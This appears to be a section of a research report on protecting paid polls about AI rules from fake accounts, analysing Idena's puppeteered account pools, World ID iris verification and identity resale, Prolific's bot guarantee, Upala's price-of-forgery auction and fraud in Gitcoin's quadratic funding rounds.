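Every one to three weeks, Idena's users log in at the same moment and have two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle shows four pictures in two orders, and only one order tells a sensible story. In one example, someone takes flour, mixes it with other ingredients, fries the dough and ends up with pancakes. Other users make the puzzles from pairs of random words, and the right answer is the one most users agree on.

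Simultaneous testing is one of Douceur's three conditions for preventing Sybil attacks without a trusted authority. Someone busy solving puzzles for one account can't solve them for another at the same time. Ohlhaver and colleagues think a few unusually quick people managed two accounts, or very rarely three, but this estimate rests on anecdotes. Users must also pass later rounds to keep their accounts.

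The fixed time makes the test easier for some people than for others. In the period Ohlhaver and colleagues studied, the test began at 13:30 UTC, which is mid-evening in Jakarta and around dawn in Los Angeles. An organiser who copied this design for a vote on AI would probably hear less from people in places where the test falls at an inconvenient hour.

### Why the locked stake did not prevent outside control

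Idena locks 20% of an account's earnings as a stake, which the owner can withdraw only by closing the account. *IIP-4*, a formal proposal for changing Idena's rules, explains that the stake makes accounts risky to buy (midenaio, 2022). Anyone who has an account's private key, a secret code, controls the account, so a seller can keep a copy of the key, close the account after the sale and take the stake. At the median reward of $14 per round, the stake would reach $28 after ten rounds if the token's price stayed the same.

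This deters people from buying a key that someone else has already seen, but not an operator who creates the account, keeps the only copy of the key and hires someone to take the test. Operators modified Idena's software so that recruits could solve the puzzles without seeing a key.

Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. In the strong form, recruits don't know that the key exists. In the semi-strong form, both the recruit and the operator have the key, but the recruit doesn't understand what it is worth. An operator who shares a key risks theft. One operator complained in Idena's community chat that someone had stolen the pool's balance, and the transactions suggest that a recruit had obtained the key and taken the stake and the pooled rewards.

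### What operators could earn

In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team they had found more than 500 people willing to take the test, or recruit others, for payment in local currency. An Indonesian operator later ran more than 1,400 paid accounts. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, though it is unclear whether anyone paid them or they thought it was a game.

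An account's reward depended on the price of Idena's token. Between January 2020 and May 2022, the reward ranged from $1.60 to $98 per round, but $2 to $14 was enough to keep operators in business. The test took about 15 minutes, including preparation. At average earnings, that time would cost an operator 28 cents in Indonesia ($1.10 an hour) and $1.05 in Russia ($4.21 an hour). Idena locked 20% of the reward, so a $2 reward left $1.60 unlocked, more than the recruit's time would cost in either country. The operator also had to pay for recruitment and computers.

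Idena also rewarded recruitment. New users needed an invitation, and according to Idena, the inviter earned a reward for each of the new user's next three successful tests. Invitation rewards made up 18% of what Idena paid out for the test sessions. Each member had only one or two invitations at a time, but an operator with hundreds of accounts could use the invitations from all of them.

Idena tried to alert recruits by adding watermarks to the test. Most did not respond, perhaps because they couldn't read the message or had no reason to care. An operator could also replace anyone who left.

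### What delegation changed

In March 2021, Idena stopped trying to suppress groups of accounts and let them form openly. Under a new system called delegation, an account could join a pool. The pool's operator ran one node, a program that helps maintain the blockchain, for all the members. The operator received the members' spendable rewards and could close their accounts and take their stakes, but the whole pool had only one vote.

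Ohlhaver and colleagues show why this made large pools more profitable. In a slightly simplified version of their formula, a pool has a accounts, each account earns r, a person's time costs t and a node costs n. The operator's profit changes from

a(r − t − n) to a(r − t) − n.

midenaio (2022), in *IIP-5*, puts the cost of renting a server for one node at $7 to $10 a month. An operator with 500 accounts and a separate server for each would therefore have saved roughly $3,500 to $5,000 a month by forming a single pool. Without delegation, a reward of $2 per round would not have covered the server.

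Idena peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022, and most of the growth was in large pools. The share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27% between June 2021 and May 2022. The table shows how delegation separated money from votes by May 2022.

| | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

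Pool operators could still gain votes by temporarily releasing accounts from their pools. *IIP-3* (Zen, 2022) describes a vote on 17 November 2021 about changing Idena's software. When support stalled just below the threshold, two pools released a significant number of accounts, which voted for the change separately and rejoined their pools after it passed. Zen lists the transactions, although Ohlhaver and colleagues say in a footnote that nobody had observed this tactic. Idena then made accounts wait after leaving a pool before they could vote, and the wait was long enough for most votes to finish.

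### How strong the evidence of control is

Ohlhaver and colleagues manually examined all 31 pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that the operator had the members' private keys. For example, many accounts joined or left a pool at the same moment or one after another. Some sent the operator rewards they had earned before joining, when the operator had not yet provided any service. Closed accounts also sent their stakes to the operator.

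All 31 pools showed signs of shared keys, although the evidence was mixed for two of them. The researchers counted pools that sent each other money as one entity, which left 23 entities. These made up less than 0.6% of the network's separate entities but controlled at least about 40% of its accounts and about 48% of its rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

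The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is strong, because delegation did not require anyone to hand over a key and hundreds of independent people would be unlikely to act in the same order at the same time. The count of 23 is less certain, because transfers between pools might be ordinary trades between separate operators, and one operator could run several pools that never exchange money. The 40% could be too low, because the researchers did not check 84 smaller pools with 21.5% of the accounts or look for operators who controlled accounts outside pools.

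It is harder to establish whether the recruits understood the arrangement, because the same transactions could come from people who knowingly gave their keys to someone they trusted. Two operators, with about 14% of all accounts between them, said they paid people to take the test. For the rest, Ohlhaver and colleagues rely partly on having found no advertisements for key-holding services and no complaints from customers, which they would have expected if so many people had knowingly made such deals. But satisfied customers might not have complained, and others might have complained in private chats in their own languages.

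When recruits sell control of their accounts to an operator, the vote is at risk whether or not they were exploited, because even a well-informed seller no longer provides an independent judgement. The question of exploitation matters much more to the recruits than to the organiser.

### What the crisis of 2022 led to

By May 2022, users feared that the network would collapse. Pool operators sold their rewards quickly, which put pressure on the token's price, and independent users saw a growing share of the money go to pools. Idena also had fewer independent nodes to protect it from attack, because each pool ran only one.

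Independent users still had most of the votes. Idena changed its rewards to depend partly on how many coins an account had locked, but votes did not depend on this stake. An account with s locked coins received a share based on s^0.9, so a larger stake earned more in total but less per coin.

For mining, the work of maintaining the blockchain, midenaio modelled how Idena's move away from equal rewards would have affected one round. The share of rewards going to independent nodes would have risen from 5.5% to 21.6%, while the share going to operators of pools with more than 50 accounts would have fallen from 47% to 32%. But most independent users would have gained nothing. The 419 with the smallest stakes would have received an average of 44 coins instead of 46, while the three with the largest would have averaged 3,655 instead of 49.

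The new formula also gave people with money a reason to control more accounts. A stake of 10,000 coins in one account has a weight of about 3,981, but the same coins spread over 100 accounts have a combined weight of about 6,310, or 58% more. midenaio presented this effect as a benefit, because bigger stakes would make each account riskier to buy.

Two of the three largest entities, the Indonesian pool and a network of unknown origin, closed after successive changes to the rewards. This fits the theory that operators took part for the money, but a falling token price could also have made them leave. Gaming continued in another form. *IIP-12* (midenaio, 2023) describes people who accepted invitations from members with large stakes, kept the account until it was verified, then closed it to collect the invitation reward and started again.

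### Whether controlling people and colluding are the same problem

Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that Idena largely succeeded in filtering out bots but failed to filter out people who acted on someone else's orders. They also claim that filtering out such people is equivalent to preventing collusion. In both cases, people coordinate their choices, either under an operator or with one another, so many accounts express fewer independent judgements than they appear to.

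They would give more influence to proposals that attract support from people who usually disagree, and combine this with peer prediction, which they expect to draw out people's knowledge. They don't want systems to search for forbidden relationships instead, because that would require intrusive surveillance.

Their equivalence holds reasonably well when an organiser can see only the votes. If 100 accounts all oppose a rule for a chatbot, one operator might control them, 100 campaigners might have agreed on a strategy, or 100 people might independently dislike the rule. A formula that reduces the weight of similar votes would treat all three cases alike. The funding platform Gitcoin and the video-rating project Tournesol have used rules that limit the influence of coordinated groups, but such rules can also limit the influence of people who honestly agree.

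The equivalence no longer holds when the organiser tries to prevent the behaviour. Letting people secretly change their votes could help someone who took a bribe but disagrees with the buyer, because the buyer could not check the final vote. It would not stop campaigners who want to vote together, or help someone whose operator has the only key.

An operator who controls many accounts also doesn't always make them vote alike. One who wants only the payment may let recruits click at random, and a formula that looks for agreement would miss them. On Idena, delegation cut the large pools' share of votes to 2.4%, even though operators kept control of the accounts and most of the money. Delegation had this effect only because operators saved money by declaring their pools, and someone who wanted the votes would have had much less reason to declare one.

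### Whether the puzzles still keep out AI

The claim that bots failed between 2019 and 2022 is plausible, but the transactions can't prove it because they don't show who or what solved a puzzle. The performance of AI at the time gives the claim some independent support. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020), a review that Berman co-wrote, cites a system that solved 60% of the puzzles, when guessing would solve half.

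AI had improved considerably by the time *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested models on thousands of early Idena puzzles. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo working from written descriptions of the pictures, solved 77.9%, and a combination of 15 models solved 85.2%. Idena's users averaged 95.3%. An account needed a score of 75% to become "verified", which gave it a vote, and 92% over at least 24 puzzles to reach the higher "human" status.

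The next table gives the chance of reaching each mark over 24 puzzles, calculated from the average scores and assuming that mistakes are independent.

| Solver | Average score | Chance of reaching 75% | Chance of reaching 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system cited in 2020 | 60% | 10% | less than 0.01% |
| Best single model | 77.9% | 73% | 2% |
| Combination of 15 models | 85.2% | 95% | 11% |
| Idena users | 95.3% | over 99% | 69% |

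On these figures, the combination of models could probably have won a vote but would usually have missed the top status. It might have done worse on later puzzles, because Idena added visual noise in August 2022 to make the pictures harder for AI to recognise. Pool operators who hired people to get past the bot filter may also have weakened it by making other puzzles easier. *IIP-7* (midenaio, 2022) reports that large pools produced puzzles centrally from templates, such as stories about waking up, which AI could learn to solve.

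The models that Plesner and colleagues tested are now at least about two years old. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all 48 stages of a CAPTCHA test, according to the OECD's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Defeats CAPTCHA, Undermining Web Security* (2026). That test did not use Idena's puzzles, but such a model would probably have little trouble putting four pictures in a sensible order. An organiser should assume that the puzzles no longer keep out AI, and that an operator could replace paid recruits with software.

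Idena has also lost at least one outside use. Human Passport, a service that scores how likely an account is to belong to a unique person, stopped accepting proof of an Idena account in January 2026 as part of a wider change to its scoring, according to its *Idena Stamp (Retired)*.

### How much carries over to a one-off paid poll

Operators on Idena could recover the cost of recruiting someone over many rounds. Suppose it costs $10 to find and train a recruit, who then wants $1 for each test, and the system pays $2 each time. The operator makes $1 per round and breaks even after ten rounds, but would lose $9 on each recruit in a one-off poll. The 40% share in Idena, which took almost three years to develop, is therefore a poor forecast of what would happen in a single poll.

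An attacker who wants to change the result might accept the loss. The first section's example required 101 votes to reverse a result, which would cost $909 at these rates. If the organiser raised the payment to $5 and the attacker still received all of it, the cost would fall to $606, unless the higher payment also attracted more honest voters. Proof that every voter was a different person would not stop this attack, because the recruits would all be different people.

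A poll has no private key that gives an operator lasting control of an account and its rewards. If the organiser pays only into bank accounts in participants' own names, an operator has to collect the money from each of them. That is an obstacle for someone who wants the payment, but an attacker who wants to sway the result could let recruits keep it and offer a bonus for a screenshot of the right vote. People can also repeatedly rent out an identity that lasts and works in many systems, as they can with some biometric identities.

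An operator may still earn recurring income when a poll runs only once, because recruits on an opt-in panel can answer surveys for many clients. A bonus for referring friends would resemble Idena's invitation reward. Equal payments across countries would also let operators exploit wage gaps, as they did on Idena, since $5 for 15 minutes is worth much more in Indonesia than in the United States. Adjusting payments to local wages would shrink the operator's margin, but participants would then receive different amounts for the same work.

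Unlike Idena, organisers of a one-off poll can keep the questions secret until the session begins. An operator who wants a particular result then has to get instructions to every recruit while the poll is open. A short session would make that harder, although a group chat might be enough.

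## World ID and identity checks on survey panels

World ID, launched as Worldcoin in 2023, relies on a company, Tools for Humanity, whose Orb device photographs people's irises and gives each person one digital identity. In Douceur's terms, Tools for Humanity is the trusted agency. Idena had no such central authority, and its users had to keep proving that they were human. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cofounded Tools for Humanity, so an OpenAI vote that used World ID would depend on another of his companies.

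### From an iris scan to an anonymous proof

To enrol a user, the World app on their phone first creates a private key and a matching public key. The Orb then links the public key to the user's iris code, according to Biometric Update. An iris code is a string of ones and zeros that describes the texture of the iris. The Orb computes it, and a server compares it with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, a copy of part of the project's white paper. If the code is new, the public key joins the list of verified keys.

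When the user later votes in a poll, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the phone holds the private key for one of the verified public keys, but not which one. The phone also derives a pseudonym from the private key and the poll's name. A person who tries to vote twice produces the same pseudonym both times, so the poll rejects the second vote. The same person has an unrelated pseudonym in another organiser's poll.

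The proof shows that someone has the key, but that person may not be the one who visited the Orb. World therefore offers a further check, in which the app takes a picture with the user's phone camera and compares it with an encrypted record from the Orb. Jeff John Roberts (2026), in Fortune's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that Zoom is adopting this check and that companies can choose which calls require it.

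### Why small error rates matter

Each new scan goes through millions of comparisons, and each comparison could produce a false match. If two different people's irises match by accident with probability m, and N people have already enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is

1 − (1 − m)^N.

With an error rate of one in ten million, a system with a million people enrolled would wrongly turn away about 10% of newcomers. With 18 million enrolled, roughly World's current size, it would turn away 83%.

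The opposite error, failing to recognise someone who comes back for a second identity, does not become more likely as more people join, because the system can catch that person only by matching them to their own earlier code.

Using both eyes changes the balance between these errors. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, another part of the white paper, compares two rules for deciding whether someone is a repeat visitor. One counts a match between either eye and an earlier scan, and the other requires both eyes to match. *Biometrics* gives single-eye error rates for an algorithm by John Daugman, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, and for one by the Japanese company NEC. Its table applies those rates to 18 million enrolled people and assumes that errors in the two eyes are independent.

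| Algorithm | Matches needed to reject someone | Newcomer wrongly rejected | Repeat visitor accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman | either eye | 98% | 1 in 51 million |
| Daugman | both eyes | 1 in 4.6 million | 1 in 3,600 |
| NEC | either eye | 30% | 1 in 490 |
| NEC | both eyes | 1 in 560 million | 1 in 11 |

The white paper concludes that a system for billions of people has to require both eyes to match, but someone who wants a second identity then has to disguise only one eye.

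The operator can also adjust how similar two codes must be to count as a match. The University of Cambridge paper *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* gives the odds of a false match at different thresholds. If up to 33% of the bits can differ, two different irises match once in 4 million comparisons. At 29%, they match once in 13 billion. With 18 million people enrolled and one eye scanned, the stricter threshold would cut the share of new users wrongly rejected from 99% to about 0.14%.

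*Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (Daugman, 2005) tested the method on 632,500 images from a border-control programme in the Middle East and found a false match rate below 1 in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. But a stricter threshold makes it easier for a repeat visitor to get through. In a 2013 evaluation, NIST, the US standards agency, found that some algorithms missed fewer than 1.5% of enrolled people when searching 1.6 million records with one eye.

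Even at a miss rate of 1.5%, one person would need about 67 visits to an Orb, on average, to get one extra identity. An attacker who wants many identities would do better to pay other people to enrol.

### Who has enrolled, and what regulators have done

The Tools for Humanity website lists 18,038,855 verified people. Some larger figures include people who have only downloaded the app. In April 2025, the project had more than 26 million ID holders, but only 12.35 million had verified themselves at an Orb, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*.

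World ID had about 1.1 million users in North America in early 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is well under 1% of the population, so a poll there that required World ID would exclude almost everyone unless the organiser brought Orbs to them. By October 2026, people in more than 150 countries could download the identity app, but full verification still required an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

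People who enrol receive WLD, the project's own cryptocurrency, where local rules allow it. The payment was worth about $20 in 2023, but its value changes with the token's price. DL News reported that the price had fallen nearly 95% from its peak in March 2024. The company's website lists about 932 million tokens distributed, or 52 for each verified person, though this total may include payments other than the enrolment reward.

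Regulators have objected to the scans and the payments. Fortune (2025) reported bans in Spain and Hong Kong, and DL News reported that a German regulator had found a breach of European data protection law. The Philippines ordered the company to stop in October 2025, according to the OECD's *Philippines Halts AI Iris-Scanning Over Data Privacy Violations* (2025). The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* also lists bans in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya.

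In late 2025, Thailand's data protection regulator ordered the company to stop exchanging cryptocurrency for scans and to delete the data of 1.2 million people. The company paused its scans and planned to challenge the order in court, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*. In January 2026, the country's Department of Special Investigation took up the case, according to The Nation Thailand's *DSI to investigate Worldcoin iris scan scandal after 1.2 million affected* (2026).

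Like World, the British identity company Yoti is in trouble with regulators. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reports that Yoti stopped offering its app to new Spanish users after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. An appeal could bring the app back.

### The privacy objection and the cryptographic reply

People can replace a stolen password but not their irises. According to The Conversation, users have to trust the company to delete their biometric data or keep it secure, and technology companies have broken such promises before.

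The company replies that its design requires little trust. Its chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, said the Orb deletes its images as soon as it verifies the user, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Queues spotted in S’pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*. Roberts reports that the company can't read the encrypted records, and quotes its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, as saying "everything is open source and auditable".

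Cryptography protects privacy better during voting than during enrolment. The zero-knowledge proof can stop a poll organiser from learning who voted, and stop the company from learning how each person voted. But to recognise someone who returns to an Orb, the system has to keep data derived from their first scan, even if the data is encrypted.

In the Thai case, a regulatory committee noted that the system refused repeat scans and concluded that it was identifying individuals, a purpose the company had not disclosed, according to BrickinfoTV. Any biometric system that allows one account per person has to do something similar, so the operator should at least tell people this before they agree to a scan.

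Deletion also conflicts with limiting each person to one identity. If the company erases someone's code but leaves their World ID active, that person can enrol again and hold two identities. The Thai order covered about 7% of the people verified at the time.

If the organiser of a paid poll sends $5 to a participant's bank account, the payment reveals who they are, even if their World ID proof does not. The organiser could ask a separate company to make the payments without giving it the answers, but participants would then have to trust the two not to share data.

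### Selling and renting verified identities

People began selling World IDs before the token launched. In 2023, the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that buyers in China, where people could not enrol, were paying $30 or less for identities from Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin project incentivizes a black market for biometric data*, the buyer could then claim the project's enrolment payment of about $20, which covered much of the price.

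The company confirmed that the trade existed but told The Block that it involved only "a few hundred instances", at a time when about 1.7 million people had signed up. But the company could count only the cases it had detected. Gizmodo reports that the company also said people had sold World IDs, not iris scans. The sellers had enrolled in person and let someone else's app receive the identity.

A police investigation in Singapore provides better evidence than the BlockBeats report, although it doesn't include prices. In August 2024, police arrested five people over the buying and selling of Worldcoin accounts (Singapore Police Force, 2024). According to preliminary police findings, three of them had recruited people to sign up, then paid cash to take over their accounts and tokens. By September, police were investigating seven people (The Star, *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly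 buying and selling Worldcoin accounts*, 2024). The company told CoinDesk (2024) that it was not under police investigation.

Thai officials later described a similar scheme, in which people took money to scan their irises so that others could use the coins. In *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*, Basu (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged in April 2026 that a black market in verified accounts still existed.

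The project has several possible defences against people who buy identities. WorldDAO's copy of its white paper lists recovery, revocation and expiry among the functions that a proof-of-personhood system needs. If sellers can recover an identity they have sold, buyers risk losing what they paid for. Idena's locked stake was supposed to deter buyers in the same way.

The phone camera check is a stronger defence because a buyer would need the original person's face each time a service required the check. But it does not stop puppeteering if the recruit is willing to take part each time.

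In March 2026, World introduced AgentKit, which lets AI agents act on behalf of people verified with World ID, according to Biometric Update. This could be useful for shopping, but a poll organiser who wants people to answer for themselves would have to ban such agents and find a way to enforce the ban.

### Personhood credentials and government identity

World ID is one version of a more general idea. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose digital credentials that show the holder is a person and reveal nothing else. Adler and colleagues say that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and the credentials rely on both limits. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, but the paper does not recommend World ID or any other system.

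A credential of this kind must meet two requirements. First, each issuer gives a person at most one credential and uses expiry dates or repeat checks to limit theft and transfer. Second, the holder uses a different pseudonym with each service, so nobody can link their activity across services, even if the services and the issuer cooperate.

Adler and colleagues want people to be able to choose among issuers. A government might give a credential to everyone with a tax number, while another issuer might rely on biometrics or on members vouching for one another. This would reduce the power of any single issuer, but one person could then hold several credentials. In the first section's paid vote, an attacker needed 101 fake votes. If the poll accepted credentials from five issuers and could not tell which belonged to the same person, 21 people with five credentials each could cast that many.

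Unlinkable pseudonyms also limit what organisers can learn from one another. An organiser can ban a cheat from its own polls, but it can't warn others, because the cheat has a different pseudonym in their polls. Sehgal and colleagues recommended combining warning signs about each survey worker across many studies, which requires the links that these credentials remove.

Governments already run digital identity systems, but many are not designed to keep users anonymous. Estonia's identity card, for example, lets citizens sign contracts online, and Adler and colleagues point out that the system is not meant to hide who is signing. Such a system suits a bank better than a poll on sensitive questions. The European Union's planned identity wallets and British Columbia's Person Credential are closer to what Adler and colleagues propose, because both are designed to let people prove one fact about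 themselves without disclosing others.

A government can use its population register to prevent duplicates, an advantage over a company that starts from nothing. But a national system leaves out people without papers and most people who live abroad. OpenAI's participants came from 19 countries, so a similar exercise would have to accept credentials from many governments, and someone with two nationalities might be able to vote twice.

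### Prolific's identity checks and guarantee

Survey panels usually check documents instead, often by asking for a photo of an identity card and a selfie. In *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific advertises "bank-grade ID verification" and more than 110 other checks before anyone reaches a study. "Bank-grade" is a marketing term, so an organiser can't use it to estimate how many false identities get through.

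Adler and colleagues doubt that document checks will keep working as AI improves, because software can already produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence. Attackers can also buy photos of real people holding their passports. These checks collect more personal data than an organiser needs to confirm that an account belongs to a person. Once an account has passed, its owner can sell it, as workers on MTurk did.

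Since 31 March 2026, Prolific has offered researchers double their money back, in credits, for submissions by AI agents. Its page promises this for "any AI agent our powerful study checks miss", but the terms cover only submissions that Prolific's own bot detector rates as "low authenticity". Prolific does not pay for a "mixed" rating, for the researcher's own suspicions, or for a person who pastes in answers from a chatbot.

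Suppose 91 agents reverse the result of a vote on an AI rule, as in the earlier example, and each submission costs the organiser $2. If the detector flags all 91, the organiser gets $364 in credits and can replace the submissions. If it flags none, the organiser gets nothing and doesn't learn that the result is wrong.

The guarantee gives Prolific a financial reason to keep agents off the platform. But every agent the detector flags also costs Prolific money, so the company has a reason not to make the detector too sensitive. Outside researchers could check for this if Prolific let them test the detector.

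The guarantee excludes researchers in Italy, Spain and Brazil, and covers only studies built with certain survey software. Prolific also advises against using the bot detector in studies where participants need assistive technology, because it may flag them by mistake. An organiser who uses it anyway could wrongly remove disabled people from a vote on how AI should treat them.

The table compares what each kind of check can establish.

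| Scheme | A human enrolled | One account per person | That human is present now | The opinion is their own | Who it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World ID | yes | yes, apart from matching errors | only with the camera check | no | people far from an Orb, in countries with bans, or unwilling to have a scan |
| Personhood credentials | yes | one per issuer | only when the issuer checks again | no | depends on the issuer |
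| Government digital identity | yes | usually one per country | depends on the login method | no | foreigners and people without papers |
| Panel document checks | usually, but AI can forge the evidence | only if the panel compares documents across accounts | only if the panel repeats the check | no | people without documents or unwilling to share them |

### The price of a forged identity

*The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) proposes measuring in dollars how much harder one scheme is to beat than another, which a table like this can't show. The price of forgery is what someone will charge to supply an identity that a given check accepts, whether they fool a scanner, forge a document or pay a real person.

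Porobov's system, Upala, would use an auction to find the price of forgery. An organiser fills a pool with money and offers a small sum to anyone who has passed the check and agrees to give up their account permanently. The offer rises slowly. When many accounts are suddenly given up for the money, the organiser records the current offer as the price of forgery, lowers the offer and starts again.

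Porobov compares paying these attackers to a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who find flaws in its software. The loss can't exceed the pool, and the organiser learns whether a fake account costs more than it can earn. Porobov works for Upala. The paper describes the method but reports no results from an auction.

The price depends partly on how many accounts an attacker can sell. Porobov's formula is

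price = cost per forgery + (fixed costs + profit) / number sold.

Suppose an attacker spends $2,000 on equipment and $5 on each forgery, and wants a profit of $1,000. If the pool has enough money to buy 100 accounts, the attacker needs $35 for each. If it has enough to buy 1,000, the attacker needs only $8 for each. A small test would therefore make the check look much safer than it would be against a large attack.

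In the first section's cost model, c/p is what an attacker spends for each fake that passes the checks. The price of forgery measures the identity's share of that cost directly, so the organiser does not need to estimate c and p separately. If an identity costs F and works in k polls, answering costs e and each poll pays r, the net cost of a counted fake is

F/k + e − r.

As a rough example from the 2023 reports, a World ID that sold for $30 and came with a $20 payment cost the buyer a net $10. If software answers for five cents and the poll pays $5, a fake vote costs the attacker $5.05 when the identity is used in only one poll, and 101 votes cost about $510. If the same identities work in three such polls, the attacker profits by about $163 per poll. The resale price is old and comes from one news site, so an organiser should not rely on it today.

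Upala's auction also wouldn't show how cheaply accounts can be rented. Selling in the auction means losing the account for good, so an honest person might refuse $100 but still cast one vote as instructed for $2 and keep the account. Porobov argues that a single number covers forgery, bribery and hired workers alike, but the auction would have to buy votes instead of accounts to measure bribery. Porobov's own figure for Idena is a rental price, about $20 a month for a verified account in 2022.

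Porobov also expects the prices of independent checks to add up, so that an account with three would cost about as much as all three together. That is reasonable if an attacker has to forge each one. But the attacker could instead hire someone who already has a passport, a World ID and a Prolific account, and get all three for one payment covering 15 minutes of that person's time.

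## Gitcoin and Tournesol: counting votes when some accounts are fake

Identity checks can't stop someone from hiring verified people, so an organiser should expect some fake accounts to be counted. The aggregation rule determines how much each one can affect the result. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, adopted a rule that makes every extra account very valuable. Tournesol, a volunteer project that rates YouTube videos, gives most new accounts little influence unless a trusted user vouches for them.

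### Why splitting a donation pays

In a Gitcoin round, people donate to projects and a pool of sponsors' money tops up the donations. The formula for the top-up, called quadratic funding, comes from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. They wanted to support projects that help many people a little, which tend to get too little money because everyone hopes someone else will pay. If n accounts donate c₁ to cₙ, the project's total is

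(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the pool pays the difference between this total and the donations.

If one account gives a project $100, the square root is 10, the total is $100 and there is no match. If 100 accounts give another project $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the total is $10,000, of which $9,900 is match. The second project gets the match because its support is broad. But Buterin and colleagues assume that the organiser can verifiably tell people apart. If one person owns the second project and all 100 accounts, that person gets the $100 back plus the $9,900 match.

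If an attacker splits $100 evenly over n accounts, the total is $100 × n. Each account after the first adds $100, and the attacker can raise that amount by donating more, whereas a paid poll's reward per fake account is fixed.

A limited matching pool, which *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) calls the more realistic case, reduces the profit. Suppose the pool holds $50,000, honest projects qualify for $500,000 under the formula, and the platform scales every match down in proportion. The attacker's claim of $9,900 then brings in about $970, or nearly $10 per account. But if the attacker puts $100 into each account instead of $1, the claim grows to $990,000 and brings in about $33,000, two-thirds of the pool. The attacker also gets back their own $10,000 through the project.

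Real people can use the same trick by agreeing to fund one another's projects, but unlike a person who runs all the accounts, they have to trust their partners. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* shows that someone who splits a donation between their own project and a partner's loses half of it if the partner does not donate in return.

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) used a related rule, quadratic voting, to ask people how AI should behave. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, 114 American internet users discussed how a chatbot should interpret a political video and then voted on changes. Under quadratic voting, the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent, so four tokens buy two votes. Someone who could split those tokens evenly across four accounts would get four votes. In this study, however, each account received its own tokens, so a fake account would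 have added as many votes as a real one.

In an earlier experiment, *Inclusive.AI* by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, people with disabilities and people from the Global South rated quadratic voting with equal tokens as the most democratic of four options. That is a good reason to consider the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule can withstand fake accounts. Identity checks also don't solve the whole problem. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two verified voters with different favourites can each gain about 41% more voting power by splitting their tokens between both favourites.

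### What Gitcoin found in its rounds

Gitcoin used a machine-learning model to look for fake accounts and had people review a random sample. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) and Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* give these figures.

| | Round 12 | Round 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users flagged | 27.9% | 35.8% |
| Share of contributions flagged | 21.7% | 26.9% |

Bernardineli estimates that fake accounts were 2.6 times as common in round 12 as in round 11 (range 1.6 to 5.1). The estimate compares shares of flagged accounts, and nobody proved that each one was fake. It also depends on how aggressively the model is set to flag accounts. In round 14 the process flagged about 1.6 times as many accounts as human reviewers would have, which would put the share nearer 22% than 36%.

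Gitcoin says it prevented a "fraud tax" of $879,000, or 25.4%, in round 14. That is about $55 per flagged account, far more than the $1.24 cost of a working US phone verification in the first section's example. But the matching funds go to projects, so an account's operator profits only if they own the project or have a deal with its owner.

Many operators of fake accounts seem to have wanted airdrops, which are free tokens that blockchain projects sometimes give to past users or donors. Gitcoin noticed a marked rise in "airdrop farming", where someone opens many accounts to collect several airdrops, compared with attempts to divert funds. These farmers are reward-seeking attackers, although Gitcoin itself paid them nothing. Their small donations still attract matching funds, so they can unintentionally move money from one honest project to another.

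Some projects promised airdrops to people who donated to them. Gitcoin treats this as bribery, and says it is possible because donors' blockchain addresses are public, so a project can check who gave. Proof of personhood would not prevent such deals.

Gitcoin introduced Gitcoin Passport, later renamed Human Passport, to make extra accounts more expensive. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), users link one or more social media accounts and can raise their score by locking up tokens. Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis* advises people who run their own rounds to admit only donors who pass this check, which it calls the best way to "guarantee the uniqueness of donors". The check can't guarantee this, because one person can own or buy several social media accounts.

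### Discounting donors who give together

Another approach changes the formula instead of checking donors. Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies* starts from the fact that the quadratic match is a sum over pairs of donors, in which donors i and j to the same project add 2√(cᵢcⱼ). Buterin proposes to multiply each pair's share by

M / (M + Tᵢⱼ)

where Tᵢⱼ adds up √(cᵢcⱼ) over every project that both donors support, and M is an amount the organiser chooses. The more two accounts give to the same projects, the less match they attract together. Gitcoin used this rule for the official results of its seventh round, according to a reply the company posted under *Pairwise coordination subsidies*.

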